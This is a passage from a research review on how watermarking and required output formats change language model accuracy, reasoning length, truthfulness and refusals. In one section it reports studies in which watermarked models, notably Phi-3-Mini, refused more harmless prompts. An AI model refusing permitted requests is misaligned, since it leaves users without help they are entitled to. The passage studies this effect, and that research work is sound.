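That audit produced the paper's main finding. A judge model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, read each explanation but was not given the correct answer or told whether the text was watermarked. It flagged invented terms, real terms used wrongly, misspellings, contradictions and conclusions built on a false premise. For each scheme, the researchers aimed for the weakest setting at which the detector detected the watermark in at least 99% of answers. For Microsoft's Phi-4-14B under SynthID, this was five candidates per match, a distortionary setting. Accuracy in the audit fell by 3.2 points, but the share of answers with the right letter and at least one flaw rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. Among correct answers alone, the share with a flaw rose from about one in seven to about one in three.

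Some of the flaws were invented names. One model wrote "pentaprazole" for the stomach drug pantoprazole, another recommended "naftifloxacin", an antibiotic that does not exist, and the potassium channels in cell membranes became "plutonium channels". Drug names are low-entropy text, so one wrong piece of a word can produce names like these. Other errors used only real words, so a spell-checker would not catch them. For example, one answer preferred beta-blockers to calcium channel blockers for patients with the lung disease COPD, although beta-blockers can constrict the airways.

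The type of error depended on the scheme. PPL mostly caused misspellings, about 70 more per 100 questions for Phi-4-14B, while SynthID and the green list caused more invented and misused terms. The medical model Lingshu-7B invented 39.2 more terms per 100 questions under SynthID, yet its accuracy fell by only 2.1 points. This is weak evidence that accuracy is stable, because the model had little accuracy to lose. It started at 23.9% on questions with five options, where guessing gets 20%. On the same questions, Lingshu-7B also described the images less faithfully. Under the green list, it made 1.14 claims per question that the image contradicted, up from 0.77.

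The watermarks also differed in how quickly errors grew as the mark got stronger. Without a watermark, Phi-4-14B built its reasoning on a false premise in about 12% of correct answers. Under SynthID, this rate stayed near 13.7% while detection rose from 48% to 84%, then jumped to 19.1% at 97% detection and 25.0% at 99%. Under the green list, it rose steadily from 14.2% to 21.6%. A provider using SynthID could therefore avoid most of the added errors by accepting 84% detection.

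These numbers depend on the judge. A physician checked it by annotating 650 outputs without knowing the model or the watermark. Rieff and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 for invented terms and 0.76 for false premises but only 0.42 for misused terms, so the counts of misused terms are less reliable. In a smaller test, a clinician rated answers to five questions per model on a scale of harm from 0 to 1. Lingshu-7B averaged about 0.27 without a watermark and between 0.5 and 0.8 with the strongest watermarks. Google's Gemma-4-31B stayed near its unwatermarked score of 0.12 under every watermark except PPL.

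In the same paper, when a model answered a question correctly both with and without the watermark, its two explanations contradicted each other in up to about 40% of cases. A large part of this may be ordinary sampling variation, since two unwatermarked runs of the same model would sometimes contradict each other too. The paper doesn't report how often that happens, but for Lingshu-7B, watermarked and unwatermarked explanations contradicted each other in 22.6% of cases even under DipMark, which hardly changed the number of invented terms.

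### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Rieff and colleagues suspect that much of the damage starts at tokens where the model commits to one interpretation of the evidence. They tested this on three image questions with Qwen-3-VL-32B by writing the first sentence of the answer and having the watermarked model continue from there. Each condition had 200 trials with varying secret keys.

One question described a five-year-old boy with swelling and blood in his urine two weeks after a skin infection, and the correct diagnosis was a kidney inflammation that follows such infections. The researchers' opening sentence described features of a different kidney disease. Without a watermark, this misleading start lowered accuracy only from 64.0% to 60.7%, but with PPL, accuracy fell to 43.5%. In the printed examples without a watermark, the model's output stated that the description didn't fit the boy's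 history. In the watermarked examples, the output treated the description as correct and used it to reach a wrong answer.

A second question began with a helpful hint, which raised accuracy from 35.3% to 53.3%. The green list with δ = 3 lowered it to 38.0%, and PPL lowered it to 39.0%. On the third question, which had another misleading start, the green list lowered accuracy from 30.7% to 14.5% at δ = 1, 10.2% at δ = 2 and 6.1% at δ = 3.

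Because the keys varied, bad luck with one key can't explain these losses. Both schemes were distortionary, so there was no reason for the effect to average out across keys. The experiment is less convincing about the mechanism, because it didn't test the watermark without the opening sentence. The watermark might have lowered accuracy by as much on its own. The printed continuations show how an early choice can redirect an answer, but the watermark acted on every token after the opening, so the accuracy figures don't isolate the effect of the first one.

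### Marking the hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write a long draft, usually hidden from the user, before they answer. A provider can watermark both the draft and the answer, or only the answer. Rieff and colleagues compared the two options for four reasoning models, using the green list at three strengths. The table gives the accuracy on the text questions and the share of answers detected at the strongest setting, δ = 5. The last column shows how much total output increases when the watermark also covers the reasoning.

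| Model | Unmarked | Answer only | Detected | Reasoning and answer | Detected | Added length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.2% | 58.9% | 96.8% | 57.2% | 98.9% | 69% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 97.7% | 82.1% | 99.6% | 56% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 92.3% | 90.8% | 92.4% | 89.8% | 99.7% | 45% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 94.6% | 94.1% | 98.8% | 77.1% | 99.5% | 36% |

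The extra length came largely from models repeating their reasoning. In one watermarked draft, the model established that a patient's calcium was normal, then expressed doubt and proposed checking again. The judge rated the watermarked drafts as less efficient and less precise in their terminology, though usually consistent with the final answer. Watermarking only the answer left output length almost unchanged and lowered accuracy by at most about two points.

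The losses were small except for Qwen-3.5-27B, whose accuracy was still 94.0% with everything watermarked at δ = 3 but fell to 77.1% at δ = 5. The experiment limited each reply to 10,000 tokens, and a model that keeps rechecking its work is more likely to reach that limit, so some of these errors may be unfinished answers.

Since users see only the final answer, watermarking the reasoning does little to help them recognise AI text. But it could help a company show that a competitor had trained on its model's reasoning without permission. Sander and colleagues trained a small model on the watermarked reasoning of a larger one and could still detect the watermark in the small model's predictions. Only a provider that wants this protection has a strong reason to accept the drop in performance from watermarking the reasoning.

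### Truthfulness and refusals

Verma and colleagues tested whether watermarks also change behaviour that developers instil through safety training. They applied the green list and the Gumbel scheme to four instruction-tuned models with up to eight billion parameters, at a temperature of 1.0. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The safety test used 3,819 harmful prompts, and the over-refusal test used 680 harmless ones from OR-Bench and XSTest.

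Verma and colleagues found that truthfulness fell in all four models under both schemes, and fell more under the green list. Phi-3-Mini produced fewer unsafe replies with a watermark, but it also refused more harmless prompts, by 14.2% under the green list and 43.5% under the Gumbel scheme. Measuring only safety would have made the watermark look like an improvement for this model. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless prompts, by 7.0% under the green list and 9.1% under the Gumbel scheme, and produced more unsafe replies, by 1.2% and 3.9% respectively. Refusals of harmless prompts barely changed in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

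It is unclear whether the 43.5% increase in refusals is relative or in percentage points. Without a watermark, Phi-3-Mini refused roughly 100 of the 680 harmless prompts, so a relative increase would mean about 44 more refusals, and a percentage-point increase would mean almost 300. If the increase is relative, the 14.2% under the green list amounts to only about 14 more refusals, which could easily be chance.

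Across more models, the effects of watermarking followed no simple pattern. In the Qwen2.5 family, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger models were safer under the green list but less safe under the Gumbel scheme. Among three models with 14 to 27 billion parameters, Mistral-Small-24B became much less truthful, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-27B stayed close to their unwatermarked scores.

Opposite shifts are easy to explain for the green list. If a single token decides between refusing and answering, the earlier calculation for δ = 2 implies that a refusal probability of 0.90 falls to 0.83 on average, while one of 0.10 rises to 0.17. The Gumbel scheme should leave both probabilities unchanged when averaged over keys, yet it produced the larger shifts in over-refusal in both Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2-7B.

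### Mathematics and code with several keys

Meta's tests of its TextSeal watermark, a distortion-free relative of the Gumbel scheme, are the best evidence on what happens when the key changes. Sander and colleagues first compared Qwen 3.5-27B with and without the watermark on 12 benchmarks, apparently with one key. At a temperature of 0.6, the average score was 70.6% in both conditions, but accuracy on the programming test HumanEval fell from 97.0% to 93.3% with the watermark. Every solution that failed only with the watermark used a Python type annotation without importing it.

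They then repeated five of the benchmarks with five secret keys and ran the unmarked model with five random seeds for comparison. The figures are mean accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds or keys. The last column shows results with repeated context masking added.

| Benchmark | Unmarked | Marked | Marked, with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 41.0 ± 1.2 | 40.6 ± 1.2 | 40.8 ± 0.9 |
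| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.9 ± 0.3 | 95.6 ± 0.3 | 95.9 ± 0.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 97.1 ± 0.9 | 97.6 ± 2.4 | 97.8 ± 0.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 50.2 ± 0.6 | 49.8 ± 0.4 | 49.7 ± 0.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.6 ± 0.5 | 87.1 ± 1.6 | 87.8 ± 0.6 |

All the differences are within about one standard deviation, and the loss on HumanEval is gone. With five keys, an average loss of more than about one point on GSM8K, or more than about two and a half points on HumanEval without masking, is unlikely, but five keys are too few to rule out smaller losses.

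Sander and colleagues also had people compare 6,000 pairs of short answers that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B wrote to everyday questions. People had no preference in 79% of pairs, and the rest split almost evenly, with 643 for the watermarked answer and 620 for the unwatermarked one. The model refused 21 questions only with the watermark and 15 only without it, which is not a significant difference. This is consistent with the shifts in Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2-7B, because ordinary questions rarely bring a model close to refusing.

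The watermarked model used an average of 240 reasoning tokens in these answers, compared with 207 without the watermark. Sander and colleagues attribute this 16% increase to sampling variation, but it appeared in every language they tested, and chance alone would rarely produce such a gap over 6,000 pairs. They used only one key, so the increase might disappear with other keys. It might also be a mild form of the longer drafts that Rieff and colleagues found.

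### Why a distortion-free watermark can appear to change behaviour

Where single-sequence non-distortion holds, the Gumbel scheme cannot shift behaviour on average over keys. Verma and colleagues suggest that the scheme changes behaviour because it restricts the randomness of sampling and so produces different replies, but those replies need not be worse. The reported shifts therefore need another explanation, and three are plausible.

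The simplest explanation is that one key happened to favour refusals. Suppose a reply starts with either "Sorry" or "Here", and the software computes its pseudorandom numbers from the last few tokens before the reply. In a chat product these tokens are often the same marker for every prompt, so every reply starts with the same numbers. If the key gives "Sorry" the number 0.9 and "Here" 0.3, the Gumbel rule picks "Sorry" whenever its probability is above 8%. If a second key swaps the two numbers, the rule picks "Sorry" only when its probability is above 92%. A model that refuses each of 680 harmless prompts with a probability of 20% would refuse all of them under the first key and none under the second, compared with about 136 without a watermark. The average refusal rate over all keys is still 20%.

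A test with one key can therefore show a large shift in either direction, and testing more prompts does not help, because they all share the same numbers. The missing import line in Meta's first HumanEval test looks like a mild case of this. Many solutions start the same way, so one key can lead to the same bad choice in several of them. Verma and colleagues don't report repeating their tests with other keys, so we can't separate the effect of the Gumbel scheme from the effect of one key in their refusal results.

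The same problem affects the weaker results in the medical tests. DipMark is distortion-free, yet it raised the share of correct but flawed answers for Phi-4-14B by 3.6 points, which Rieff and colleagues call statistically significant. Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.6 points of accuracy under DipMark and 4.3 under the distortion-free Gumbel scheme. The significance test accounts for random variation in the choice of questions but not in the choice of watermark key, which was fixed.

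The plain Gumbel scheme is distortion-free only for single tokens. When contexts repeat, it can cause loops that keep a model from finishing its answer, and that loss does not average out. Sander and colleagues gave a reasoning model 5,000 mathematics problems at a temperature of 1.0 and kept only the solutions that were complete, free of repetition and correct as far as their software could check. They kept 48.0% of the unmarked solutions but only 39.8% of those marked with the plain Gumbel scheme, a loss of about eight points on long reasoning. SynthID, at 48.2%, and TextSeal, at 47.0%, largely avoided the problem.

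The third explanation is how the Gumbel scheme was implemented. To get several different replies to one prompt, Verma and colleagues changed it to draw a token at random from the adjusted scores instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. They acknowledge that this version is not distortion-free. It lowers a token's probability from 0.90 to about 0.82, slightly below the average of 0.83 for a green list with δ = 2. By the same calculation, it lowers a probability of 0.99 to about 0.96. The paper doesn't make clear whether this version or the original produced the reported shifts.

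The explanations fit different parts of the results. One key can raise the refusal rate in one model and lower it in another, because models differ in their vocabularies and in how they phrase a refusal. Truthfulness fell in all four models, which is more typical of real distortion or of loops. Running the original scheme with five or ten keys would take little compute and settle most of these questions.

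### Choosing among several samples

Verma and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they call alignment resampling. The watermarked model writes several replies to the same prompt, a reward model trained on human preferences scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. They derive a lower bound on the result, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution:

average score with n marked replies − average score unmarked ≥ σ · √(ln n) / √(π · ln 2) − ε

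Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores and ε is the average loss from the watermark. The first term is 0.56σ for two replies and 0.80σ for four, so four replies make up for a loss of up to 0.80σ. Each further reply adds less than the one before.

Choosing from two to four replies mostly restored truthfulness and safety to the unwatermarked level or above, including in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Detection barely changed. For Llama-3.1-8B with the green-list watermark, the detector missed 6.5% of single replies and 6.4% of those chosen from two, at a false positive rate of about 6%. Choosing the reply with the lowest perplexity instead did not help with the green-list watermark, because a fluent reply can still be unsafe or false.

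The comparison favours resampling, however, because the watermarked model got up to four attempts and the unmarked model only one. Choosing among several replies would improve the unmarked model too, so resampling compensates for the watermark's harm without removing it, and a provider could have used the same computation to produce better unmarked replies. Resampling also multiplies the computation needed to generate text by the number of replies. With the Gumbel scheme, it requires the distortionary version, because the original gives the same reply every time. A scheme that already varies its replies, such as TextSeal with its two keys, might avoid this requirement, but Verma and colleagues didn't test one.

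### Leaving important tokens unmarked

Another approach is to weaken the watermark where a wrong token would matter most. Earlier schemes did not watermark tokens that the model was nearly certain about. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Watermarking Quality for LLMs via Contextual Generation States Awareness*, argue that this can leave the most important tokens unprotected, because a model is often unsure about the number or fact on which the answer depends. In their example, Llama-2-13B solves a word problem correctly without a watermark but gets a key figure wrong with a green-list watermark, while perplexity hardly changes.

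Context-aware watermarking uses a small neural network to estimate how important each token is. The network receives the 100 highest probabilities at the previous, current and next positions. It learned from human-written answers in which GPT-4o had labeled the parts that determine quality. The method leaves a token unmarked if its score is above a threshold, and otherwise adjusts the watermark's strength to the score. It looks ahead to the next position by computing the continuations for all candidate tokens in parallel, which avoids most of the delay.

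Yang and colleagues tested context-aware watermarking on GSM8K and on sociology questions from MMLU, using Llama 2 and Vicuna models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Every model lost accuracy under the existing watermarks. The context-aware watermark was about as detectable as a strong watermark and left accuracy about as high as a weak one did. These models are old and small, and their replies were limited to 200 tokens. Qwen 3.5-27B scored about 96% on GSM8K with and without the TextSeal watermark, so it is uncertain how much a current model would gain from context-aware watermarking on school mathematics.

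### Which settings resemble real products

Google's published design for Gemini uses a distortion-free tournament and masks repeated contexts within a reply. The tests closest to this design are the medical runs with two candidates per match and Meta's runs with masking. In both, accuracy stayed close to that of unwatermarked text. The rise from 11.4% to 26.3% in correct but flawed answers occurred at a much stronger setting, which Rieff and colleagues chose because earlier researchers treated 99% detection as the level that regulation would require. With the distortion-free tournament, the detection rate for medical answers of a few hundred words ranged from 23% to 91%, depending on the model. Requiring 99% detection on texts this short would push many providers towards distortionary settings, although longer texts can reach high detection rates without them.

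Verma and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which is higher than the roughly 0.7 they give for many products. They found that losses became noticeable above 0.6, so their results probably overstate the effect in a typical product. All the models in these tests have open weights, because outsiders can't switch off the watermark in a commercial service to make a comparison. The largest has 70 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may respond differently.

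A provider also cannot rely entirely on averages over keys, because if it uses one key for months, its users get the effects of that key. On HumanEval, the standard deviation of accuracy across keys was 2.4 points without masking and 0.7 with it. Masking within a reply does not address opening tokens that thousands of conversations share, and these tokens may determine whether the model refuses. The software that Rieff and colleagues used leaves the first four tokens of every reply unmarked, which keeps the key from influencing those tokens and barely weakens detection.

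## Experiments on required output formats

Requiring an output format can lower a model's accuracy because the prompt describes the format or because the decoder blocks tokens that would break the format. Since the first large study, researchers have disagreed about which matters more.

### The answer before the reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-3-8B, under four conditions. The model wrote free text; wrote free text that a second model call converted to the required format; followed a prompt asking for JSON, XML or YAML; or ran in JSON mode, a provider's setting for producing valid JSON. On school mathematics and two puzzles, accuracy generally fell as the conditions became stricter. On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat free text, perhaps because it narrowed the choice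 of answers.

One of the large losses was on the Last Letter puzzle, in which the model joins the last letters of four names. It occurred because GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply, so it answered before working through the puzzle.

A word problem from the same paper shows why the order matters. Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime, and she works 45 hours. If the reasoning comes first, the model writes that 40 hours earn $400 and that 5 hours at $12 earn $60. When it reaches the answer field, both amounts are already in the text, and 460 is nearly certain. If the answer comes first, the reply begins

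`{"answer":`

and the next token has to start the number. The model now has no written steps to rely on, and wrong totals such as 450 (45 hours at $10) or 540 (45 hours at $12) compete with 460. Suppose it gets the total right 40% of the time without working, and each of three written steps right 98% of the time. Reasoning first then gives the correct answer 94% of the time. Once the software has drawn "450", the reasoning that follows can't change it.

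Both replies are valid JSON with the same fields, so the program that reads them should accept both. A developer could cause the problem by accident, because software that sorts field names alphabetically puts "answer" before "reason".

An instruction in plain language can have the same effect. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. With a ten-line prompt containing instructions to reason in four steps, the model chose driving, the correct answer, in all 20 trials. A commercial product's prompt of more than 60 lines contained the same four steps plus an instruction to lead with specifics. With that prompt, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One reply began with "Walk" and then reasoned correctly to the opposite conclusion.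 The longer prompt differed in many other ways, and the experiment used only one question, so it illustrates how the effect can arise but can't measure its size.

### The dispute over prompts and scoring

*Say What You Mean*, by Kurt, makes the main objection to Tam's study. It was published by .txt, a company that sells structured-generation software. Kurt found that the study used different prompts for different conditions. For Llama-3-8B on the Last Letter puzzle, the prompt for JSON mode included an instruction to use a tool, but didn't name the tool, the fields or JSON itself. The study's chart showed accuracy below 10% in this condition and about 70% with free text. With a prompt that described the fields and gave an example, Kurt got 73% without blocking tokens that would break the format, and 77% with blocking.

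The test had 150 questions, so blocking added only about six correct answers. That is weak evidence of a benefit, especially from a company with a commercial interest in finding one. The result more strongly supports the conclusion that the prompt caused the original loss of about 60 points.

The scoring method affected measured accuracy almost as much. Kurt took one set of Tam's recorded free-text replies and extracted the answers in three ways. Accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with a second language model, and 61% with a more flexible pattern.

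Tam's figures contain a similar problem. When the prompt asked for JSON and specified its fields, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 87.0% to 23.4%. But the parser failed on 60% of the model's JSON replies to that test, so most of the fall probably reflects unreadable output rather than bad arithmetic. Parsing failures don't explain every loss, since Llama-3-8B lost 38 points on the Last Letter puzzle in JSON when only 0.15% of its replies failed to parse.

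### Separating the request from the blocking

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) designed an experiment in *The Format Tax* to separate the two effects. They define the format tax as performance with free text minus performance with a required format. They tested six open-weight and four commercial models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning tests were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. Each prompt contained the task and a grammar for the format, some examples, or both. They ran each prompt with and without blocking.

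The six open-weight models, three tests and four formats, each with and without blocking, make 144 comparisons with free text. Accuracy was significantly lower with the format in 72 of them and significantly higher in 4. At the 5% threshold that Lee and colleagues used, chance alone would produce about seven significant results, split evenly between losses and gains, so it could explain the four gains but not most of the 72 losses.

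When the prompt included both a grammar and examples, the request lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the blocking lowered them by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, test and format with a significant effect, 36 already showed it with the request alone. Adding examples or a fuller description of the format didn't remove the loss.

The table shows results for each model, averaged over the three tests, the formats and the prompts. The last two columns give the change from free text in percentage points.

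| Model | Accuracy, free text | Request only | Request and blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano (closed) | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano (closed) | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
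| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Model size doesn't explain the differences, since Qwen3-32B lost far more than Olmo-3.1-32B. The three newer closed models lost nothing on average from the request, and Lee and colleagues can't say why, because the developers don't publish their training methods. Much of the gain for GPT-5.4-nano and Grok came from the logic puzzles, where the required fields seem to have led the models to work through the clues more carefully. Olmo-3.1-32B also did better on the puzzles in a required format, but that was because 16% of its free-text replies were guesses without any reasoning.

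Blocking generally does little harm, but GPT-5.4-nano is the exception. Blocking did not harm its results with JSON, but with XML it lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems by 59.4 points. Replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and the answer field often held a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". With the same XML prompt and blocking, the older GPT-5-nano got 86.7% on the same problems, while GPT-5.4-nano got 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model on structured output mainly in JSON. The proof that masking can't harm a permitted answer does not apply here, because the constraint also covered the reasoning field.

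Lee and colleagues counted a correct answer even if the reply broke the required format. For mathematics, they first used a script to compare answers and found an average loss of 10.1 points, but the script often missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup. When a judge model compared the answers instead, the measured loss fell to 6.6 points, so about a third of the original figure was due to scoring errors.

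On 500 open-ended writing tasks, requesting LaTeX also lowered a judge's quality score by 4.8 to 15.7 points out of 100, depending on the model. Removing the markup before judging made little difference, so the judge wasn't simply penalising LaTeX commands.

### Constraints under identical prompts

Nguyen and colleagues, whose proof covers masking answers, also tested masking on ten open-weight models and used an eleventh to convert free text into the required format. They kept the prompt the same with and without constraints and distinguished three types of constraint. Format constraints enforce only the structure, such as a JSON object with an answer field that accepts any text. Validity constraints also use information in the task about the answer, for example that it has exactly four letters. Reasoning constraints restrict the model's reasoning.

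Format and validity constraints together matched or beat free decoding for every model on school mathematics, the Last Letter puzzle and a harder version of the puzzle with eight names. The table shows accuracy on the four-name puzzle. In the middle columns, the model reasons freely and then writes a JSON answer. In the last column, it reasons inside a JSON field with both constraints on.

| Model | Free reasoning, no constraint | Format constraint | Format and validity | Reasoning inside JSON |
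|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% | 93.3% |

The format constraint had almost no effect here, because these models nearly always wrote a readable answer without it. The gains came from validity constraints. In one case, a model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". Requiring exactly four letters changed the answer to "oyaa". This improvement depends on information about the answer, such as its length, that many tasks don't provide.

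Constraints on how a model reasons had mixed effects. Requiring the reasoning to begin with "Let's think step by step" lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on competition mathematics from 62.2% to 55.6%. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.3%, a change well within the variation between runs.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried a constraint that contradicted the prompt. The prompt asked whether a film review was "Positive" or "Negative", but the decoder blocked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points across four models. The researchers consider the result promising for filtering prohibited words, since the models mostly kept the right meaning, but it also shows that blocking the word a model would normally use can reduce accuracy.

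Differences in scoring explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and *The Format Tax*, where blocking lowered scores by 1.6 points. As in their proof, Nguyen and colleagues count an unreadable reply as wrong, even if it contains correct JSON inside a Markdown code block. By this standard, Gemma2-9B scored 0% on school mathematics in JSON without constraints and 86.7% with them. In Lee's experiment, 55.7% of replies followed the format without blocking, compared with 92.2% with it. Under Nguyen's scoring, the score without blocking could not have exceeded 55.7%, so blocking would probably have looked like a large benefit. The right standard depends on whether a person or a program reads the output.

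### A valid object with the wrong contents

Strict scoring also has a weakness, because a score that counts only valid outputs can rise while the answers get worse. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured this in three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The models were given simple synthetic problems, with either a prompt that asked for JSON or a decoder that enforced a schema containing only the answer. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

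When Ray counted only correct answers in usable JSON, the difference shrank to one percentage point, 12.0% against 11.0%. Most of the correct answers lost under enforcement had been in a form that software couldn't use. SmolLM2-1.7B improved with enforcement because it had followed the format so poorly without it.

In a second, more worrying test, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with and without enforcement, but enforcing the format lowered the share with the correct details from 91.5% to 48.0%. In 102 of the 104 failures, the only error was the duration. For one 30-minute meeting, the model produced an entry that a calendar program would accept, with the right person, date and time but a length of 180 minutes.

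This result is hard to reconcile with the no-harm proof, which implies that blocking invalid tokens under the same prompt should leave at least 91.5% of the entries correct, so something else must have differed. The decoder's grammar may have been stricter than the validator about details such as spacing or field order, or the prompts may not have matched exactly. Ray does not identify the cause, but SmolLM2's accuracy in the main test changed when the model ran on different serving software, so the implementation evidently matters. Even with the proof, developers would need to check the contents of the output in their own system.

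### Long schemas and spare capacity

Requested formats also vary in how much they require. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested commercial models on 100 hard mathematics problems, using JSON schemas of increasing length and without blocking any tokens. The shortest schema had only an answer field, and the next added one field for reasoning. The longest was 1,774 characters and required, among other things, a restatement of the problem, a list of likely mistakes and a check of every step.

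| Model | Free text | Answer only | One reasoning field | List of steps | Full schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

GPT-4o lost 39 points when the schema had no field for reasoning, and adding one restored them. The full schema caused large losses in every model except Sonnet. Haiku 4.5 lost nothing in *The Format Tax*, but that doesn't contradict Fan's results. *The Format Tax* used short schemas, and Haiku lost nothing with short schemas in Fan's tests either.

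Fan attributes the losses to a lack of spare capacity. On this account, tracking brackets, fields and quotation marks competes with the reasoning, so a model can do both on easy problems but not on problems near the limit of its ability. On school mathematics, where all four models scored at least 90% with free text, JSON changed accuracy by no more than four points. Fan also asked for the same sections in ordinary prose, to check whether the long instructions caused the losses. In the main test, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% with free text, 53.7% with the prose sections and 34.3% with JSON.

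Most of Haiku's loss came from the limit on reply length. Fan limited replies to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies hit the limit. Raising it to 8,192 tokens reduced the loss from 36.2 points to 4.7. GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for the capacity explanation, because none of its replies hit the limit and raising it barely helped. However, nobody measured capacity directly. Haiku and Sonnet solved about the same share of the problems with free text, so their free-text accuracy alone would not have predicted which of them would fail.

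Sonnet's immunity is also uncertain. When Fan repeated the full-schema test later, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%, while its other scores stayed stable. Fan attributes this to a change in Anthropic's serving software. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the study, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems when it had to use JSON. That net loss of seven problems isn't statistically significant.

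A causal analysis suggests smaller effects. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models through Causal Inference*, Fan, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found no causal effect of the output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. They suggest that other differences between conditions may explain some of the losses in earlier work, as Kurt found in Tam's prompts. Fan's results on school mathematics fit this finding, but those on hard problems do not. Averaging over many easy tasks can therefore make a format look harmless even when it causes serious losses on a few hard ones.

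### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Most of the loss disappears when the model finishes reasoning before it has to produce the format. The simplest way to arrange this is to have the model answer in free text and then convert the answer in a second call. In *The Format Tax*, this significantly improved accuracy over a single formatted reply in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Letting the model think in a hidden draft before a formatted reply gained 9.2 points on average, but it significantly reduced accuracy in 11 of the 72 comparisons and did not restore writing quality.

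A third method, from *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), needs only one call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the software then enforces the format. In the later experiments, the trigger is the token that would normally end the reply, so the constraint starts only after the model has finished its working. This method adds fewer than 15 tokens, whereas making two calls nearly doubles the token count.

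The gain comes from the text that precedes the answer. In Lee and colleagues' data, 71% of formatted replies were shorter than the free-text reply to the same question, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong most often where the format had changed the reply's length the most. With a hidden draft, the amount of thinking depended mainly on the question and hardly on the format. Writing the JSON afterward is then a low-entropy task, because the model only has to copy a result already in the text.

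There is also a theoretical reason to let a model write out its working. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning tokens, can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. When a model writes out intermediate steps, it can use its own earlier output, so it can spread a long calculation over several passes through the network.

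Fan's experiments support this explanation. When the prompt told models to solve the problem first and then fill in the JSON, Haiku recovered about 80% of its lost accuracy and GPT-4o-mini about 87%. By contrast, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 10% when it had to reply with a function call, which consists only of the arguments for another program. When the function call was optional, it scored 57%, but it used the function in only 8 of 100 replies.

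A model can still make errors when it formats its answer in a second call. When the second prompt contained a LaTeX grammar but no examples, Qwen3-8B lost 36.3 points on the logic puzzles, slightly more than it lost with a single call. Developers who separate reasoning from formatting therefore still have to test the conversion.

### Missing tests

Nearly all of these experiments use short questions with one correct answer and schemas with a few fields, so they can't show a loss of variety, for example. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models open questions such as "Name a tree". Average surprisal, a measure of how unusual an answer is, fell from 1.80 bits in ordinary replies to 1.58 in formatted ones. Only six of the 44 models changed significantly individually, all towards the most common answer, and the most distinctive model lost 1.31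 bits. An accuracy test would have missed this because any tree is a correct answer.

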